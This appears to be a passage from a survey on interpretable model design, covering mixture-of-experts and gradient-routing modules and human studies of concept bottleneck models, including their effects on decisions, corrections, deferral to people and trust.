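Other designs attach names to large blocks of parameters instead of directions. In mixture-of-experts models, these blocks are the experts that a router selects. Gao and colleagues count such routing as built-in interpretability because one can trace the path an input takes, and they mention more complicated training as its main drawback. However, tracing the path explains little if nobody knows what the experts do. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found no obvious sign that experts specialised by subject. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in code.

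Developers can instead choose what each module is for before training it. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan and colleagues trained a separate expert for each of several kinds of text, such as legal and medical writing, using only text of that kind. Removing an expert made the model much worse at predicting the corresponding text. The experts' names reliably describe their training data, but they don't identify which features of, for example, legal writing an expert has learned.

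*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on networks in the human brain. The experts first learn from a small set of examples sorted by kind of reasoning. A router then learns to choose between them. Finally, the whole model trains on a large collection of ordinary instructions with no labels for the experts, so their roles could in principle drift.

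The experts kept distinct roles. Removing one substantially lowered scores on the benchmarks that needed it; without the logic expert, for instance, the model became much worse at mathematics. Users can also favour one expert over another to make an answer more social or more logical. But "logic" covers arithmetic, deduction and much else, so if the model gets a sum wrong, knowing that the logic expert handled it isn't enough to tell whether the model misread a number or chose the wrong operation.

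Gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), specialises parts of a network without using a router. The developer decides which parameters each kind of training example may change, and a mask blocks the gradients to the other parameters during backpropagation. The team trained a small language model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about forests into a set of extra units. After they deleted these units, the model became much worse at predicting forest stories but kept most of its ability on other stories.

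The method also worked when only some of the forest stories had labels. Once the extra units had become useful for forests, the model used them for unlabelled forest stories too, and so learned less about forests in the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Absorption can also make a module learn things its label doesn't cover. When the researchers directed the learning for the token "California" to one number in the hidden state, that number also came to affect related words, including the names of other states.

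Deleting a block gives causal evidence of what the model needs it for, which a list of contributions can't provide by itself. It is weaker evidence that the block's name is accurate. Mathematics scores would also drop if the "logic" expert mainly handled numerals, and a block can hold a good deal that none of the benchmarks require. To check the name, developers would have to vary numerals, arithmetic and deduction separately and see which ones the deletion impairs.

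## Do people judge and decide better with concept explanations?

A concept explanation may be clear to people, help them predict when the model will be wrong, or lead them to better decisions than they would make without it. These benefits don't always occur together. For example, a radiologist may find "severe, because of bone spurs" clear and still accept a wrong grade. Much of the research on correcting concept values, including that of Koh and colleagues, simulates a user who knows every true value instead of studying real people.

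### Clear steps and predictable failures

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge both clarity and failures. Its neural module network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes, and stores intermediate results so that a later module can compare them. The sequence of modules for a question is called its layout. At each step, the network runs every module and averages the results using learned weights. This lets it learn layouts from final answers alone, although it can also learn them from expert-written examples. The study compared this network with MAC, which also works in steps but has no separate modules.

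Raters saw which words and image regions each network focused on at every step and scored how clear its reasoning was. In another test, people predicted whether the network's final answer was right without seeing it. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Right or wrong answers predicted | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
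| Modules, layouts learned from answers | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Raters found the modular networks much clearer than MAC. This may be partly because MAC always took 12 steps, more than the modular network needed on average. The network with expert layouts had the highest clarity score, but people predicted its failures no better than chance.

Hu and colleagues suspect that supervising the layouts taught the network to produce an intuitive sequence of steps that didn't match how it solved the problem. This is plausible, given how often modules perform each other's functions when only the answers are supervised. But the margins of error in the table overlap, so the 8-point difference between the two modular networks could be due to chance.

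### Deciding with and without concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, directly measured people's decisions in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and its aggregator was a weighted sum trained on true concept values.

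The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four groups. One group worked alone, one saw the model's answer, one also saw which concepts the model had detected, and one could also change those concepts and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants never learned whether their own answers were right.

| Support | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
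|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, the odds of a correct classification were 1.44 times as high for people who saw the model's answer as for people working alone, 1.75 times as high for those who also saw the concepts, and 1.65 times as high for those who could also edit them. All three improvements were significant, but the differences between the three groups were not. On sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and neither did significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

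Participants were more likely to edit a concept when the model had got it wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Editing was associated with better decisions only for sparrows, where participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they had not.

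About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Excluding them made no difference on emails.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models, especially editable ones, can help people do better than they would alone or with AI support that gives no explanations. They expect this benefit when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people actively use them. The evidence for an advantage over AI support without explanations depends heavily on excluding people who did not edit concepts. Those who chose to edit may have been more careful from the start, and the study had no matching way to remove less careful people from the group that saw only the AI's answers. Bogani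 and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because it would have raised accuracy on emails too. That is a fair point, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

It is also unclear why concepts were more useful for sparrows than for emails. Sparrows were less familiar, but their concepts were also easier to agree on. Two researchers independently labelled the items and agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts and 74% of the email concepts. Some email modules also performed poorly. In a test on 1,000 emails, the attachment module found only 7% of the emails labelled with that concept.

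The comparison with people who had no support is less reliable for sparrows than for emails. The team excluded 38% of the people recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may have underestimated the benefit of support.

### Doctors and Blackjack players

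*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept models with experts and lay people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. Participants could adjust each concept with a slider, and those who did were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

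In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards. Half the players used a model that was 98.9% accurate, and the rest used one that was 81.3% accurate. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

| Support | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
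| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts led to a statistically significant improvement in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction, but using the sliders did not. Each group had only 13 players, and they chose whether to use the sliders, so the last two rows are weak evidence of the sliders' effect. Even the best group did worse than the accurate model would have done alone.

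The players' and doctors' corrections often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts. About half of the doctors' adjustments, and two thirds of the players', were attempts to see how the model would react or changes they were unsure of, whereas simulated users only correct mistakes.

In a broader study of clinicians, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a model's predictions reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it.

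### Choosing which concept to check

People who have 112 bird attributes to check will probably not check them all. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model choose what to ask. It gives each unchecked concept the score

*α* × uncertainty + *β* × influence − *γ* × cost,

asks about the concept with the highest score, updates its answer and repeats until the budget runs out. The three weights come from tests on separate data, and the method rescales the quantities so that they are comparable.

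Uncertainty is the entropy of the module's prediction. For a yes/no concept, it is 1 bit when the output is 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when the output is 0.95. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current answer once the concept is known. Suppose the current answer has a probability of 0.6 and the "black wing" output is 0.5. If confirming the black wing would raise the answer's probability to 0.9 and denying it would lower it to 0.1, the average is 0.5, down 0.1 from 0.6, so the influence is 0.1.

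Taking the average first can hide an important concept. If the two possible probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, their average would be 0.6 and the influence would be zero, even though the user's reply could change the answer. The uncertainty term partly makes up for this, and on birds, using both terms worked better than using either alone.

Each chest x-ray concept had a difficulty score of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it was to label. For bird images, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, choosing questions for each image worked better than asking them in one fixed order. The abstract reports a gain of 5–10% from five questions, but the results section reports 20–25%.

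The replies came from the dataset's labels, but the concepts a model is uncertain about are often hard for a person to see. For one photograph, the model's queries covered the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of its closed wings. The labels included both because they describe the species, but a person looking at the photograph might have to guess.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) choose combinations of up to three concepts for users to check together. They first train a small set of shallow decision trees to imitate the aggregator. For each image, they find the combinations whose contributions differ most between classes, since an error there could easily change the answer. On birds, the trees were less accurate than the original aggregator (75.9% compared with 79.8%), but more accurate after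 users had checked three combinations.

Three doctoral students labelled the concepts in news articles and restaurant reviews that the model had misclassified. The trees' suggestions corrected more answers, in fewer steps, than random suggestions or those from a weighted sum. In one case, the model gave five stars to a review that praised the restaurant but complained about loud music. Correcting the concept "Customer Expectations", which the review didn't mention, produced the right rating of four. However, the test covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often checking concepts would make right answers wrong.

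A model can also select concepts to keep its explanation short, without anyone checking them. *ReCAP* (2026) criticises most methods that do this for assuming that the concept predictions are correct. A module that is reliable on average may fail on a blurred scan, and the explanation may then include a finding that isn't there, even if the diagnosis is right.

### Letting one correction change other concepts

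Some models described earlier, such as Park's, let one correction update related concepts. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a small extra network. After each correction, the network takes in the model's predictions, with the user's corrections in place, and outputs a new value for every concept. The method then restores the values the user supplied, so only the other concepts change.

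The researchers train this network by simulating a series of corrections on each training image and penalising errors in all the concepts after every step. The original model can stay unchanged. The revised values also determine which concept the user should check next, by picking the one whose value is closest to 0.5. If confirming white wings makes a white belly almost certain, the user can check something else next. Accuracy improved much less when concepts were chosen without using the revised values.

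Accuracy on birds, where the team corrected related attributes in groups, reached its maximum of 93.9% after about 16 corrections instead of 24. Accuracy on animals reached 98% after 12 instead of 19. The benefit was small on photographs of celebrities, which had only eight concepts, some of them poorly labelled.

All these corrections came from true labels. A mistaken correction would spread in the same way, so a user who wrongly confirmed white wings could make the "white belly" output wrong too.

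### When corrections are costly or wrong

Asking a person is worthwhile only if they are likely to be right when the model is wrong and the improvement justifies the effort. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to make this judgement for each concept and for the final answer. Each predictor has the extra option of handing the decision to a person. A wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1, and handing over a decision carries a penalty of *λ*, plus 1 if the person gets it wrong.

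Suppose a module has a 20% chance of being wrong about a concept and a person has a 5% chance. The expected loss is 0.20 with the module's answer and *λ* + 0.05 with the person's, where *λ* is the penalty for asking, so the person should be asked when *λ* is below 0.15. If the person would be wrong 25% of the time, asking increases the expected loss even when *λ* is 0.

With artificial data and a person who was always right, raising *λ* from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the share of final answers given by the model rather than the person from 30% to 83%. Human help also made up for missing concepts. On small photographs whose concepts did not distinguish cats from deer, the model reached 98.4% accuracy when there was no penalty for asking for help, and left about 18% of the final answers to a human. When *λ* was 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

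The results for birds were less encouraging when people could be wrong about the concepts. Pugnana and colleagues simulated these mistakes using the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and referring concepts to people no longer improved the model's final answers. Imperfect help could still be useful for a particular image. For one sparrow, the model referred only five of the 112 concepts, including some partly hidden by grass or the angle of the photograph. The replies contained errors but still led to the right species.

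Users may also be unsure whether a concept is present, which they can't express by choosing between "present" and "absent". *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduced a version of the bird dataset in which people rated their confidence in each attribute. Training on such labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

### Misplaced trust

Concept explanations could lead people to accept wrong answers by making them look well reasoned. The usual reply to this worry is that concepts are easier to check than answers. For example, someone who cannot tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can still see whether a bird's chest is striped.

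The email study by Bogani and colleagues supports this reply. When the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. There was no such benefit in the sparrow study. Its averages imply that, when the model was wrong, people working alone were right roughly 70% of the time, people who saw only the answer 55%, and people who also saw the concepts 50%. People who could edit the concepts were right about 60% of the time, or 65% among those who edited at least one. These differences were not significant, but they suggest that the model's mistakes misled people whether or not they saw an explanation.

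Wrong concepts can also make people distrust a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked at pictures that the model had classified correctly despite getting some concepts wrong. With each wrong concept, the odds of agreeing with the model fell by 28% among people who could not edit the concepts and rose slightly among those who could. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Perhaps people are less inclined to reject an answer if they can correct a wrong concept and see that the answer stays the same.

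Blackjack players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves for which they had used the sliders and on 77% of the others. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, so Furby and colleagues see signs of over-trust, which they consider a particular danger for people without expertise. The doctors, by contrast, agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images for which they used the sliders and on 82% of the rest, while the model was right on 70% overall. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped the doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the doctors may simply have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer.

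Concepts show little sign of inflating the trust people report. In both studies by Bogani and colleagues, overall trust was about the same with and without concepts. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only answers to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

People can also confirm that every concept is right and still not know why the model chose its answer. In the email and sparrow studies, participants saw each of six concepts as either detected or not, but the aggregator used graded values. The instructions warned that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers.
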